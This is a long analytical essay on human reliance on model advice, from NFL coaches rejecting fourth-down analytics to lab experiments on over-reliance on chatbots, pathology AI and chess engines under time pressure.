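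An overall agreement rate can mislead too, because many fourth downs are obvious kicks. In Romer's sample, coaches agreed with his analysis on 64% of decisions but rejected 90% of its recommendations to go for it. A coach who never went for it would have agreed with the analysis 60% of the time. Anyone checking for under-reliance should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of recommendation, especially the kind people find uncomfortable.

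### Matching the model without following it

These figures measure how often coaches' decisions matched the models' advice, not whether coaches were following it. The league introduced the model behind its adherence figures after the 2020 season and applied it to earlier games, so no coach in 2017 could have rejected its advice. Some coaches who agree with the models may not be following them either. Dan Campbell's Detroit Lions made more fourth-down attempts than any other team from 2021 to 2025, but Campbell said in October 2026 that he does no big study of fourth downs and simply does what he believes in (Smith, 2026, *Dan Campbell*).

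League rules have also limited what a coach can consult during play. According to AP's *NFL sideline tech inches forward, still no video*, the tablets introduced on the sideline in 2014 showed photographs of earlier plays but not video, and had no internet access. The following winter, NBC News' *iPhone on the Sidelines?* reported that the league allowed no computers in the coaches' booth, the room above the field where some of the staff sit. An NFL equipment page from around the same time lists 16 league-issued tablets for each bench and 12 for the booth, for viewing still images. These accounts are about a decade old, and the equipment has changed since. College rules published by SDCFOA, a football officials' association, explicitly ban analytics from the tablets that teams may use.

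Coaches in the professional game have therefore received the advice through another person. The NFL describes an analyst in the Ravens' booth who gives Harbaugh win probabilities. It also describes Indianapolis Colts analysts who prepare with the coaches during the week and then speak to them by headset. Much of the work has to go into charts agreed before the game.

A coach who kicks despite a strong recommendation not to may have rejected the advice, never heard it, or heard a number without learning how strong the recommendation was. A team can distinguish these cases by recording what the analyst said. Public data lack this record, so they overstate deliberate rejection by an unknown amount.

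### What the coach can see and the model lacks

A coach may also have a good reason to disagree. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, found one that researchers had missed for decades. Coaches could see how far they were from a first down, but the official record gives the distance only in whole yards. Analysts had treated every "fourth and 1" as the same situation, though the distance could be anything from a fraction of an inch to just under two yards.

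Lopez, who worked for the league, used tracking data from 2017 to 2019 to recover the exact distances. On fourth and 1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards, while teams that kicked needed 0.98. Teams that went for it succeeded about 79% of the time with only inches to go, but about 55% of the time at the long end of fourth and 1. Earlier studies had therefore judged the teams that kicked by the results of teams with an easier task.

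He then repeated an earlier estimate of what coaches were losing by kicking too often. A more aggressive approach was worth 0.35 extra wins per team per season when distance was measured in whole yards, but only 0.22 when it was measured exactly. About 40% of the apparent under-reliance therefore came from a gap in the model's data. The remaining benefit was clearly above zero, at 2.2 percentage points of win probability per decision.

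Other gaps may have the same effect. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Daly-Grafstein on a related bias. Teams that are good at short-yardage plays go for it on fourth down more often, so their results make going for it look better than it would be for an average team.

Romer had already concluded that such knowledge could not explain everything. If coaches were kicking because they knew their chances were unusually poor, they should have gone for it when their chances were unusually good, and those attempts should have succeeded more often than average. But the 1,338 fourth-down attempts he checked did almost exactly as well as third-down plays predicted. In their own half of the field, coaches also went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs where it was the better choice on average, so they would have needed bad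 news implausibly often to justify their kicks. Accounting for private information reduces the estimate of under-reliance, as Lopez showed, but a large part remains.

After the playoffs of January 2026, critics made the opposite complaint, that coaches were following models too readily. The Denver Broncos led the New England Patriots 7–0 in the second quarter when they faced fourth and 1, 14 yards from the goal line. Their coach, Sean Payton, went for it instead of kicking a field goal. The pass fell incomplete, and Denver lost 10–7 in the snow. The Chicago Bears had also gambled repeatedly on fourth down in their loss to the Los Angeles Rams. In PFSN's *Former Cowboys Head Coach, Ex-NFL QB Rip Analytics Movement*, the former coach Jason Garrett and the former quarterback Chris Simms argued that coaches had stopped judging each situation for themselves.

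Some of their objections fit into the break-even formula. Payton knew that snow was coming, that he had a backup quarterback and that his defence was playing very well. The quarterback and the weather lower the chance of success, and a strong defence makes a ten-point lead more valuable, which raises W_kick. A general model may not account for any of this, and as the earlier example showed, a small error in W_kick can reverse the recommendation. One incomplete pass doesn't show whether Payton was wrong, and PFSN's article assumes that he was trusting a model but doesn't report what anyone told him.

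Simms also argued that a failed attempt deflates a team, and that no formula allows for this. Such an effect would lower W_fail. With the first set of illustrative values, a drop from 0.44 to 0.42 raises the break-even chance from 37.5% to about 44%. But success should also lift a team, and raising W_success from 0.60 to 0.62 brings the figure down to 40%. Romer looked for momentum after 636 very bad plays and 628 touchdowns, and found no evidence of it.

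Garrett objected that a coach faces perhaps 25 fourth downs in a season, too few to justify always going for it. That is a good reason not to judge a policy by one team's results. It is a weaker criticism of the models, which are based on data from every team's games over many seasons, though even that may be less evidence than it seems.

### How sure the model is

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, examined how much confidence fourth-down recommendations deserve. Their data from 2006 to 2021 contained 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games with a winner. All the plays in a game share one result, so they are not independent evidence about who wins. Earlier simulations by the same researchers suggested that this dependence roughly halves the effective amount of data.

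The researchers used bootstrapping to see how much the recommendations depended on chance. They built 101 alternative versions of football history by drawing games at random from the real record, with some games appearing more than once and others not at all. They then fitted a new model to each version and counted how many models favoured the same choice. The recommendation was solid if nearly all of them did, but if they split about evenly, the original model's preference may have been due to which games happened to be in the data.

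One of their examples is a 2023 game in which the Patriots trailed the Colts by four points in the third quarter and had fourth and 3, 17 yards from the goal line. Ben Baldwin's widely followed public model strongly recommended going for it, estimating a gain of 3.6 percentage points over a field goal. Brill and colleagues estimated the values as follows.

| Outcome or choice | Chance of winning |
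|---|---|
| Try a field goal | 39.7% |
| Go for it and fail | 32.5% |
| Go for it and succeed | 49.9% |
| Go for it, with a 48% chance of success | 40.8% |

The break-even chance is about 41%, so going for it was still better, but by only 1.1 points. The field goal came out ahead in 44% of the refitted models, and the effect of going for it could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of four points to a gain of five. The researchers estimated from past behaviour that a typical coach would kick in this situation 85% of the time. The evidence that kicking is a mistake is weak, although a critic using Baldwin's chart would call it a clear one.

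Brill and colleagues counted a fourth-down recommendation as confident when at least 83% of their refitted models agreed. Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, they were confident in 48% of recommendations, and they classed 27% as uncertain and the rest as leaning one way. Even where the estimated gain was under one point, they were confident in about a fifth of recommendations.

The researchers argue that analysts should not criticise coaches over the uncertain decisions. Leaving those decisions out makes the test much fairer to coaches, but they still do badly on it. Coaches kicked 91% of the time when the researchers were confident that kicking was right, but went for it only 49% of the time when the researchers were confident that going for it was right.

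That 49% is close to the league's figures for strong recommendations, which rose from 43% in 2018 to 53% in 2020. The two sources use different models and cover slightly different years. Still, if uncertainty were the main reason for rejecting advice, coaches should have followed the confident recommendations much more than about half the time.

Even the confident recommendations may be less reliable than they look. Refitting a model to different games reveals errors due to chance, but not errors that every version shares. The models did not include the exact distance needed or the play the coach had in mind. The Eagles, for example, had a short-yardage play that worked far more often than the league average. The 49% therefore includes some rejections that were good decisions, because the coach knew more than the model. Lopez's correction suggests that such cases explain enough of the rejections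 to matter, but not all of them.

### Caution and blame

Some of the remaining gap may come from coaches wanting something other than the highest chance of winning. Sandholtz and colleagues tried to measure this by assuming that each choice was the best way to pursue some goal, then working backwards from the choices to the goal.

They described a coach's goal by how much weight it gives to bad outcomes. Suppose that going for it has a 60% chance of success and gives a win probability of 0.60 if it succeeds and 0.44 if it fails, while kicking gives 0.50 for certain. Going for it is better on average, at 0.536. But a coach who ranks each option's possible results from worst to best and looks only at the 30th percentile will compare 0.44 with 0.50, and kick. A coach who looks at the 50th percentile will compare 0.60 with 0.50, and go for it. A lower percentile therefore means a more cautious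 coach. Using expected points in place of win probability, the researchers found the percentiles that best reproduced coaches' choices from 2014 to 2022, and did the same for the recommendations of Baldwin's model.

Coaches were more cautious than the model in almost every situation, and most cautious in their own half of the field, where a failed attempt gives the opponents an easy chance to score. They also behaved similarly to one another there, but differed widely in the opponents' half. They became more tolerant of risk over the nine seasons. Their decisions were closest to the model's late in games they were losing, and in the opponents' half when they had less than a 5% chance of winning.

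Fear of blame would produce this pattern, because a coach risks little criticism by gambling when the team is almost certain to lose, but may appear to have thrown the game away by gambling when it is close. Another, simpler explanation is that the right choice takes less skill when a team is well behind with little time left, since anyone can see that a punt will not win the game.

The method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that every choice served some goal. A coach who misjudged the odds would look the same as one who judged them correctly and disliked the risk. By this measure, Baldwin's model also seemed more cautious in its team's own half, even though it has the same goal everywhere on the field. The researchers did not expect this and suspect that bias in the data is partly responsible, so some of the difference they found between the two halves may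 have nothing to do with coaches' attitudes.

In *Risk it or kick it?*, BYU's account of the study, Nathan Sandholtz says coaches consider their reputation and how owners, managers and fans see them. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but the study did not measure those pressures. Romer's figures suggest how strong they would have to be. In his example of the team needing one yard, a coach who was indifferent between punting and going for it would have to weigh a fall in the chance of winning about three times as heavily as an equal rise. Romer also noted that if coaches are punished more for unusual failures than rewarded for unusual successes, they will tend to copy each other. This could keep a cautious habit going, but it doesn't explain why coaches were cautious in the first place.

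Blame can also push coaches the other way. Garrett warned that a coach with a reputation as a gambler may feel obliged to keep gambling. Such a coach might follow an aggressive recommendation even after noticing a good reason to reject it. So far the criticism has not made coaches more cautious across the league. By late October 2026 the Bears' coach, Ben Johnson, was going for it even more often than Campbell, according to Smith (2026), in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more*. In November, Smith (2026), in *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches*, described Campbell and New England's coach as the two most aggressive that year.

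### Telling the causes apart

The remedy depends on why the coach ignores the advice. If the model misses something the coach can see, it needs to be improved, while a coach who fears criticism may need public support from the team's owner. Each cause should also leave a different pattern in the records.

| Reason for rejecting advice | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Private information | Rejections become rarer once the model receives the missing fact, such as the exact distance |
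| Justified doubt | Rejections concentrate where refitted models disagree |
| Fear of blame | Rejections become rarer when the decision is private, or when the risky choice becomes common |
| Attachment to one's own judgement | People reject advice that contradicts an answer they have already given, even with no audience and no extra information |

Private information and justified doubt are the explanations to check first, because a team can do so using records it already has. It can add the missing facts to the model, set aside the recommendations that were too close to call, and count the remaining rejections. If these are still frequent and mostly in one direction, as they were for football coaches, the team has good evidence of under-reliance. Measuring whether each override improved the outcome is a separate task.

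Fear of blame and attachment to one's own judgement are harder to separate. A coach who always prefers to kick will reject the same recommendations whether he is afraid of the newspapers or confident in his own opinion. The Lebanese players kept their answers with almost nobody to blame them, so under-reliance does not require blame, though blame may still matter in a stadium. A team could learn more by privately asking its coach what he would do in a given situation before the analyst speaks. If he favours going for it but kicks during the game, the likely problem is pressure. If he favours kicking from the start and a strong recommendation does not change his mind, the more likely cause is confidence in his own judgement.

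## Finding out whether bad advice is being followed

Bad advice that a coach follows is harder to find in the records than good advice he rejects. A rejection leaves a recorded disagreement that someone can look into later, but following bad advice looks like the agreement recorded for most decisions. A good model also makes few mistakes to study. If it is right on 98 of every 100 decisions, only two of them give its user a chance to show that he can catch an error.

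A tester can get round this by including some cases where the tester knows the advice is wrong. People also need to attempt similar cases without advice, for comparison. If they over-rely on the advice, they will be less accurate when it is wrong than when they have none.

### What the test measures

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran this test on 359 people in a laboratory. Each person answered seven problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A third of the participants worked alone, and the rest were free to consult a chatbot. The researchers had given the chatbot hidden instructions so that, on each problem, it offered either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with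 a short explanation.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

If the chatbot was right half the time, people who had it answered about 51% of problems correctly, compared with 46% for people working alone. Someone who compared only these totals would conclude that the chatbot helped and miss that accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when it was wrong.

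The score without advice is just as necessary for judging how much harm wrong advice does. People who opened the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, but more than half of the answers from people without it were wrong too. Participants opened the chatbot on only 53% of the problems where it was wrong. If it affected only those answers, the 14-point loss works out at about 27 right answers lost for every 100 times someone consulted it on those problems. Most of the people who agreed with a wrong answer would therefore probably have got the problem wrong anyway.

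Shaw and Nave call adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their figures show that wrong advice lowered accuracy, but not how closely people examined the advice. Someone who checked the explanation and was fooled by it counts the same as someone who never read it.

### Three experiments with a clock

Three experiments compared how people treat advice with and without time pressure. Only one of them used experts.

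In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), members of the public worked on logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. The best medicine earned one point, the second-best earned half a point, and any other was wrong. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so anyone who always followed it would average 0.70 points per puzzle.

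Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half had countdowns on the screen, including one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle. Those who answered first then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

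Rosbach and colleagues measured how much weight each expert gave to the AI's advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and then answered 30% gave it a weight of 0.5. They also counted the cases in which an expert was right at first, saw a wrong answer from the AI and then changed to a wrong answer.

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the same kind of problems as before. This time everyone could use the chatbot on all but one problem, which served as a comparison. They gave 228 participants 30 seconds per problem and the others as long as they liked.

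| Experiment | Measure | No clock | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown first | Flawed advice followed | 41% | 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | Flawed advice followed | 36% | 44% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Weight given to all advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right answers overturned by wrong advice, as a share of all answers | 7% | 7% |
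| Shaw and Nave | Wrong advice followed, when people opened the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The rows measure different things, so their levels can't be compared. Swaroop and colleagues counted every answer that matched a flawed recommendation, even if the person would have chosen it anyway. Half of the flawed recommendations were second-best medicines that still earned half a point.

The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all the answers given with the AI's help, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It therefore understates how often the experts were misled when the AI was wrong. But the figure could also be too high, because nobody repeated the task after two weeks without the AI. Some of the reversals may be experts disagreeing with their own earlier estimates, as people often do on this task.

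### Whether the clock makes people follow more bad advice

The clearest evidence comes from the alien puzzles. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, time pressure raised the share of flawed advice that people followed by 18 percentage points. When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the share rose by only eight points, which the researchers describe as a marginal increase.

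Even this result depended on the experiment's design. In an earlier version, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown, and the rise from 51% to 56% was too small to distinguish from chance. People who had worked against the clock kept working faster after it was removed. A coach who wants to know how his staff behave under pressure could make the same mistake by testing them with a clock and then without one.

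The pathologists also gave the advice more weight when they had only ten seconds, but wrong advice overturned 19 right answers out of 280 both with the countdown and without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true figure, compared with 19 without it. This difference may be due to chance, because there were so few cases and they varied so widely.

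Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure opened a chatbot slightly less often than people with unlimited time. When they did open it, they followed its wrong answers about as often, but they followed its right answers less often, 67.4% of the time instead of 80.3%. The drop may be partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

Earlier research is just as divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues mention work by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less.

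Most of these results could be explained by the time it takes to change an answer, which may lead people in a hurry to keep whichever answer they start with. Swaroop and colleagues expected something like this from research on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. Time pressure would then make people more likely to follow a recommendation that appears with the problem, but more likely to keep their own answer if they have already committed to one.

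The pathologists had given their own estimates two weeks earlier and had probably forgotten most of them, so the AI's figure was a natural starting point. Shaw and Nave's participants had to read the problem, decide to ask for help and open the chatbot within the 30 seconds. Many of those who opened it had probably already decided to rely on it, whether or not they were timed. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by giving people the same task under all of these conditions.

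Asking people to answer first also has a drawback. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people judged first and then sometimes received advice. Those who correctly gave up a wrong answer were no more confident than those who made a mistake. People were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. People who have already decided may be better protected against bad advice but less willing to accept good advice, as the Lebanese chess players were.

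### What the extra mistakes cost

In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure followed more of the bad advice, but this did surprisingly little damage to their scores. Time pressure cut the average score of people working alone from 0.66 to 0.51. The average for people who saw the advice first fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, because most of the advice was good and they no longer had time to do as well without it. The advice therefore raised the average score by 0.11 points per puzzle without time pressure and by 0.23 with it.

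Seeing the advice first also saved time. Under pressure, people who did so spent 41 seconds on each puzzle, while those who answered first spent 55 seconds and averaged 0.76 points per puzzle. At those speeds, seeing the advice first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes, and answering first would earn about 17. For someone with a long queue of similar decisions, the time saved would justify the extra over-reliance.

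A chess player would need a different calculation. Saving 14 seconds on a move helps only if the player can use them later, because the number of moves does not depend on how fast they play. One bad move after 30 good ones can also lose a nearly won game, so an average score per decision is not enough to predict the result.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, time pressure lowered people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but it didn't make them follow more bad advice. Among those who used the chatbot on at least two problems, this accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. People who rejected the chatbot's answer may have had too little time to find the right one. A test that recorded only how often people followed the chatbot would have shown no effect of time pressure.

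When the chatbot was right, the same people's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3%. It fell twice as far, from 51.5% to 34.0%, among those who used the chatbot once or never. Good advice therefore seems to have reduced the effect of time pressure, although people chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

The pathology study shows that advice can improve most estimates and still spoil decisions. With the AI's help, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth, by about two percentage points without the countdown and three with it. But when counting overturned answers, the study treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA test. By that standard, experts who switched to the AI's side of the threshold corrected 29 wrong answers and spoiled 38 right ones.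 A fourth-down decision also depends on which side of a threshold an estimate falls. A model could therefore improve a coach's estimates of his chances in general and still mislead him in close cases, where a small error can change the decision.

### The people who follow it

People who followed flawed advice early in the alien experiment tended to keep following it. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how much of it they followed. The half who followed less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without it, while the other half did not reliably beat the AI. Part of this difference comes from how the groups were chosen, since following bad advice lowers a person's score. But when the researchers split people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes, the same difference mostly appeared in the next ten.

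Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would follow flawed advice, so a short trial with known errors would be a better way to find these people. On the harder puzzles, under time pressure, those who tended to follow flawed advice scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that delaying the advice may be worth the time only for some people and some decisions.

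The more experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. So did those who had been more confident when working alone, though this effect was weaker. The measure does not separate right advice from wrong, so these results do not show that either group used the advice better.

### Confidence in oneself and in the machine

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*, studied the role of confidence more closely by giving 30 chess puzzles to 100 people who knew the rules. In every puzzle, the player could force checkmate in four moves but had to choose only the next one. Each player picked a move, saw an AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. The player then learned whether that choice was good or bad, and rated both their own ability and the AI's.

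The AI suggested either the best move or the seventh best, which the engine always evaluated as losing. For half of the players, it was right 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. For the others, it went from 20% to 80%. Nobody told the players that its accuracy would change. The experiment had no clock for each move, so it shows how trust develops over a series of decisions, but not how time pressure affects that trust.

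Players gained five points for a good move, lost five for a bad one, and earned a cash bonus if their final score was above 40. A player who followed every suggestion would have scored an average of about 30 if the AI started well, and about −30 if it started badly. To have a good chance of the bonus, players had to notice when the advice was poor or find good moves of their own.

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), the same researchers report that players' confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, determined whether they accepted a suggestion. Some players followed a bad suggestion, learned that the move was bad, and concluded that they were bad at chess. This loss of confidence made them more likely to accept later suggestions from the same AI.

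The feedback may have encouraged this. Players learned whether their final move was good, but not whether their first idea would have been better, so a player who had abandoned a good move for a bad one had no way to see that his own judgement had been right. Someone reviewing a game with a chess engine can easily check whether the first idea was better, provided the player wrote it down.

The team has also studied people designing trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that the designers' confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well. This suggests that a run of good advice does not repair the damage bad advice does to trust. The designers' confidence in themselves fell when the AI's accuracy changed, whether for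 better or worse.

Acceptance depended on different things in the two tasks. Among the designers, confidence in the AI and confidence in themselves both affected it, in opposite directions. Among the chess players, only self-confidence did, so they could lose trust in the AI and still be just as likely to follow it. These players were not experts, and many may have felt that a doubtful suggestion was still better than their own. A master might behave more like the designers.

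Shaw and Nave's results also seem to conflict with the chess experiment, because people who said they trusted AI more were much more likely to follow the chatbot, including when it was wrong. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust in AI after the problems were over, so people may have reported more trust because they had relied on the chatbot. Their study also compared different people with each other, while Chong and colleagues tracked how each player's opinion of one particular AI changed.

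People can feel more confident with an adviser that is often wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They had received no feedback, whereas the chess players learned after every puzzle whether they had moved well, and lost confidence when the AI was poor. An adviser may make people feel surer until they learn their results, and they may then blame themselves for the bad ones. In either case, confidence is a poor guide to over-reliance, and asking people how much they trust a machine cannot replace testing what they do when it is wrong.

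### Better advice and less checking

A better AI can also make its user worse at catching errors. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua showed this in a 2022 experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with an AI's help. He randomly gave some recruiters a better AI than others. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application, were more likely to simply accept its recommendation, and made less accurate final assessments than those with the worse AI. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

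The recruiters were not necessarily being careless. Checking advice takes effort, and it pays off only when the advice is wrong. Let q be the chance that the advice is right, d the chance that checking a wrong recommendation leads to the right answer, V what avoiding a mistake is worth to the person, and c what checking costs. Checking is worthwhile when:

(1 − q) × d × V > c

In an invented example, d is 0.6, V is 10 and c is 1. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking brings an average benefit of 1.5, which exceeds c. The person checks, catches 60% of the errors, and ends up right 90% of the time. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the benefit of checking falls to 0.9, which is below c. The person stops checking and is right 85% of the time, five points less than with the less accurate AI.

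An employer may want a check that the employee doesn't consider worthwhile. If a mistake harms the employer twice as much as the employee, checking the better AI is worth 1.8 to the employer but still only 0.9 to the employee who has to do it. Time pressure makes this problem worse by raising c.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of their 450 participants 20 cents plus an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those who received neither money nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

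The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, and even people given both did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. On the one problem without the chatbot, they answered correctly 64.2% of the time. When the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, they were right only 45.5% of the time, a loss of 19 points. In the other group, accuracy fell 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. Rewards and feedback together made people more accurate in every situation, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm done by a wrong answer.

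### Errors that are rare until someone looks for them

Dell'Acqua's result suggests that the number of errors planted in these tests may affect how carefully people check the advice. The AI in the alien puzzles gave flawed advice 40% of the time, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. A modern chess engine makes far fewer mistakes, so people who use one every day have less reason to check it and might miss a larger share of its errors than these experiments suggest.

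People who follow a larger share of bad advice could still suffer less harm if the advice is rarely bad. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure who saw the advice first followed 59% of the flawed recommendations, or about 24 for every 100 puzzles. Someone who never questioned a machine that was right 98% of the time would follow every one of its errors, but that would be only two in every 100 decisions. A tester should therefore report both the share of bad advice that people follow and how many bad decisions this produces in every 100.

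That reassurance depends on the errors staying rare, which is less certain in a contest. Aliens, tissue samples and job applications do not respond to a decision, and even the chess puzzles ended after a single move, before an opponent could exploit a mistake. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* studied a format closer to real play, in which one partner chooses which piece to move, the other decides where it goes, and the game continues against an opponent.

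An opponent who knows a machine's weakness can exploit it on purpose, as the program that beat KataGo did in game after game. This can happen even if the adviser isn't deceptive. A player who followed KataGo without question would have done very well against ordinary opponents but lost nearly every game against that program. A test based only on the ordinary games would have shown almost no harmful over-reliance. When the advice is for a player or a team, the planted errors should therefore include mistakes in the kinds of position an opponent would choose, even if those positions have rarely come up before.

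## Choosing what the machine says and when it says it

Most people in these experiments received a complete answer, which they could accept or reject, but the same machine could have given them less. A chess engine can name the best move, warn the player that the position is critical, narrow the choice to a few moves, or show nothing. An action signal names the move, while an attention signal warns that the current decision matters without recommending a move.

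An attention signal can help a chess player by showing when to spend time looking for a good move, even though the player still has to find it. Players regularly solve puzzles that they would miss in a game, partly because they know a puzzle has something to find.

A wrong action signal can lead a player to make a bad move, whereas a false alarm only wastes time. A missing alarm can be worse than a false one, because a player who expects a warning at every critical moment may assume that no warning means there is nothing to look for. Participants in the early cockpit simulations made this mistake.

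### Naming the move or flagging the moment

Poulidis and colleagues compared action and attention signals directly. They studied about 300 players, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments, and in the rest players had no help.

Naming the move and flagging the moment were both better than no help. Naming the move improved the immediate decision most, and players made that decision quickly. But in the moves that followed, they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and had trouble getting back into their rhythm. Flagging the moment made players slow down and think. It improved the immediate decision by less, but they also played better afterwards.

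The researchers call the drop after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect, and think it happens because players put in less effort and are less prepared for what comes next. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." A player who copies a move has to start the next decision from nothing, because they haven't considered the opponent's likely replies, as players usually do when they work out a move themselves.

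Another possible explanation is that the engine's move may lead to a kind of position that the player would never have chosen and does not know how to handle. If laziness is the problem, showing the expected replies along with the move might help, but if the positions are too hard, the engine should recommend a different move. A study could distinguish between these explanations by comparing players who were shown the best move with players of equal strength who found the same move after a warning. Both groups would face the same position and differ only in their preparation.

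Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals, which name the move, from attention signals, which only warn that a position is critical. Less experienced players got less out of a warning, presumably because knowing that a position is critical is little use to someone who cannot find the move. The paper does not make clear whether the 70% covers only the flagged decision or the later moves too. If it covers only the flagged decision, experts could still do better overall with warnings, provided their later moves improved enough to make up the missing benefit of less than 30%. If it already includes the later moves, naming the move helped more overall, even for experts.

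The result also depends on having time to think. Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection, and give the example of a cockpit alert that tells a pilot which way to turn to avoid a collision. In chess, a warning without a recommended move could harm a player with ten seconds left if it led them to use eight of those seconds on one move.

A football coach has little use for an attention signal on fourth down, because he already knows the decision matters. A warning would be more useful for decisions that are easy to overlook, such as whether to call a timeout before the clock runs down. On fourth down, an analyst can name the choice and add how strongly the model favours it. This takes only a few more words and tells the coach whether his own doubts could reasonably change the decision.

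Who triggers the advice may also matter. In a three-month study of chess clubs described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who received only controlled, automatic help improved by 64%.

### What good timing is worth

A coach with less than a minute can take in perhaps one or two pieces of advice, so someone has to choose which decisions the advice should cover. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) estimates how much that choice is worth. The paper is about cheating at chess, but its figures apply equally to advice that the rules allow.

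Both players in his simulations were copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. White could receive a few moves from a much stronger copy, rated 3190, and always played them. Each average comes from a million games.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move, as soon as the gain passes a fixed threshold | 0.656 |
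| One move, timed by a stopping rule | 0.705 |
| Two moves, timed by a stopping rule | 0.822 |

The score without help is slightly above half because White moves first. A single strong move at a random moment did not raise the score, since most moves in a game are either easy or unimportant. Five strong moves at random moments raised it less than one at a well-chosen moment. With two strong moves at well-chosen moments, White scored more than the 0.76 that a player can expect against someone rated 200 points lower.

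The threshold method is the simpler of the two ways to choose when to help. Before each of White's moves, the helper sampled several moves that the weak engine might play and several of its own, and compared how good the resulting positions were on average. It stepped in the first time its own moves were better by about a fifth of a point in expected score. This can go wrong if a bigger opportunity comes after the help has been used, or if the gap never reaches the threshold.

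The stopping rule deals with both problems by comparing the gain from helping now with the gain from waiting:

Help now if U ≥ V + θ

U, the gain from helping now, is White's expected final score if White plays the strong move and then continues alone, minus the expected score if White plays its own move and continues alone. V is the gain White can expect from saving the help for the best later moment. The last term, θ, is a small margin that Keren tuned by trial.

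Suppose the strong move would add 0.15 to White's expected score. Early in the game, the expected gain from waiting might be 0.20, so the helper should stay silent. Near the end, when few chances remain, it might be 0.05, so the helper should suggest the move. Keren estimated V from 100,000 stored games, using the move number and the evaluations over the last few moves. None of the rules he tried led the helper to step in during the first five moves.

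The stopping rule also measured the gain differently. It predicted the effect on the final result, given that the weak player would have to finish the game, while the threshold method measured the immediate improvement in the position. Keren credits this difference for the stopping rule's better scores, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

Keren also played out two versions of each game, one in which the helper stepped in when the rule was first met and one in which it waited for the next opportunity. Counting only the better result raised the average from 0.705 to 0.743. He takes this as a sign that the timing could still improve. But some of the increase must come from luck, because the better of two results will on average beat a single result even if neither moment was a better choice.

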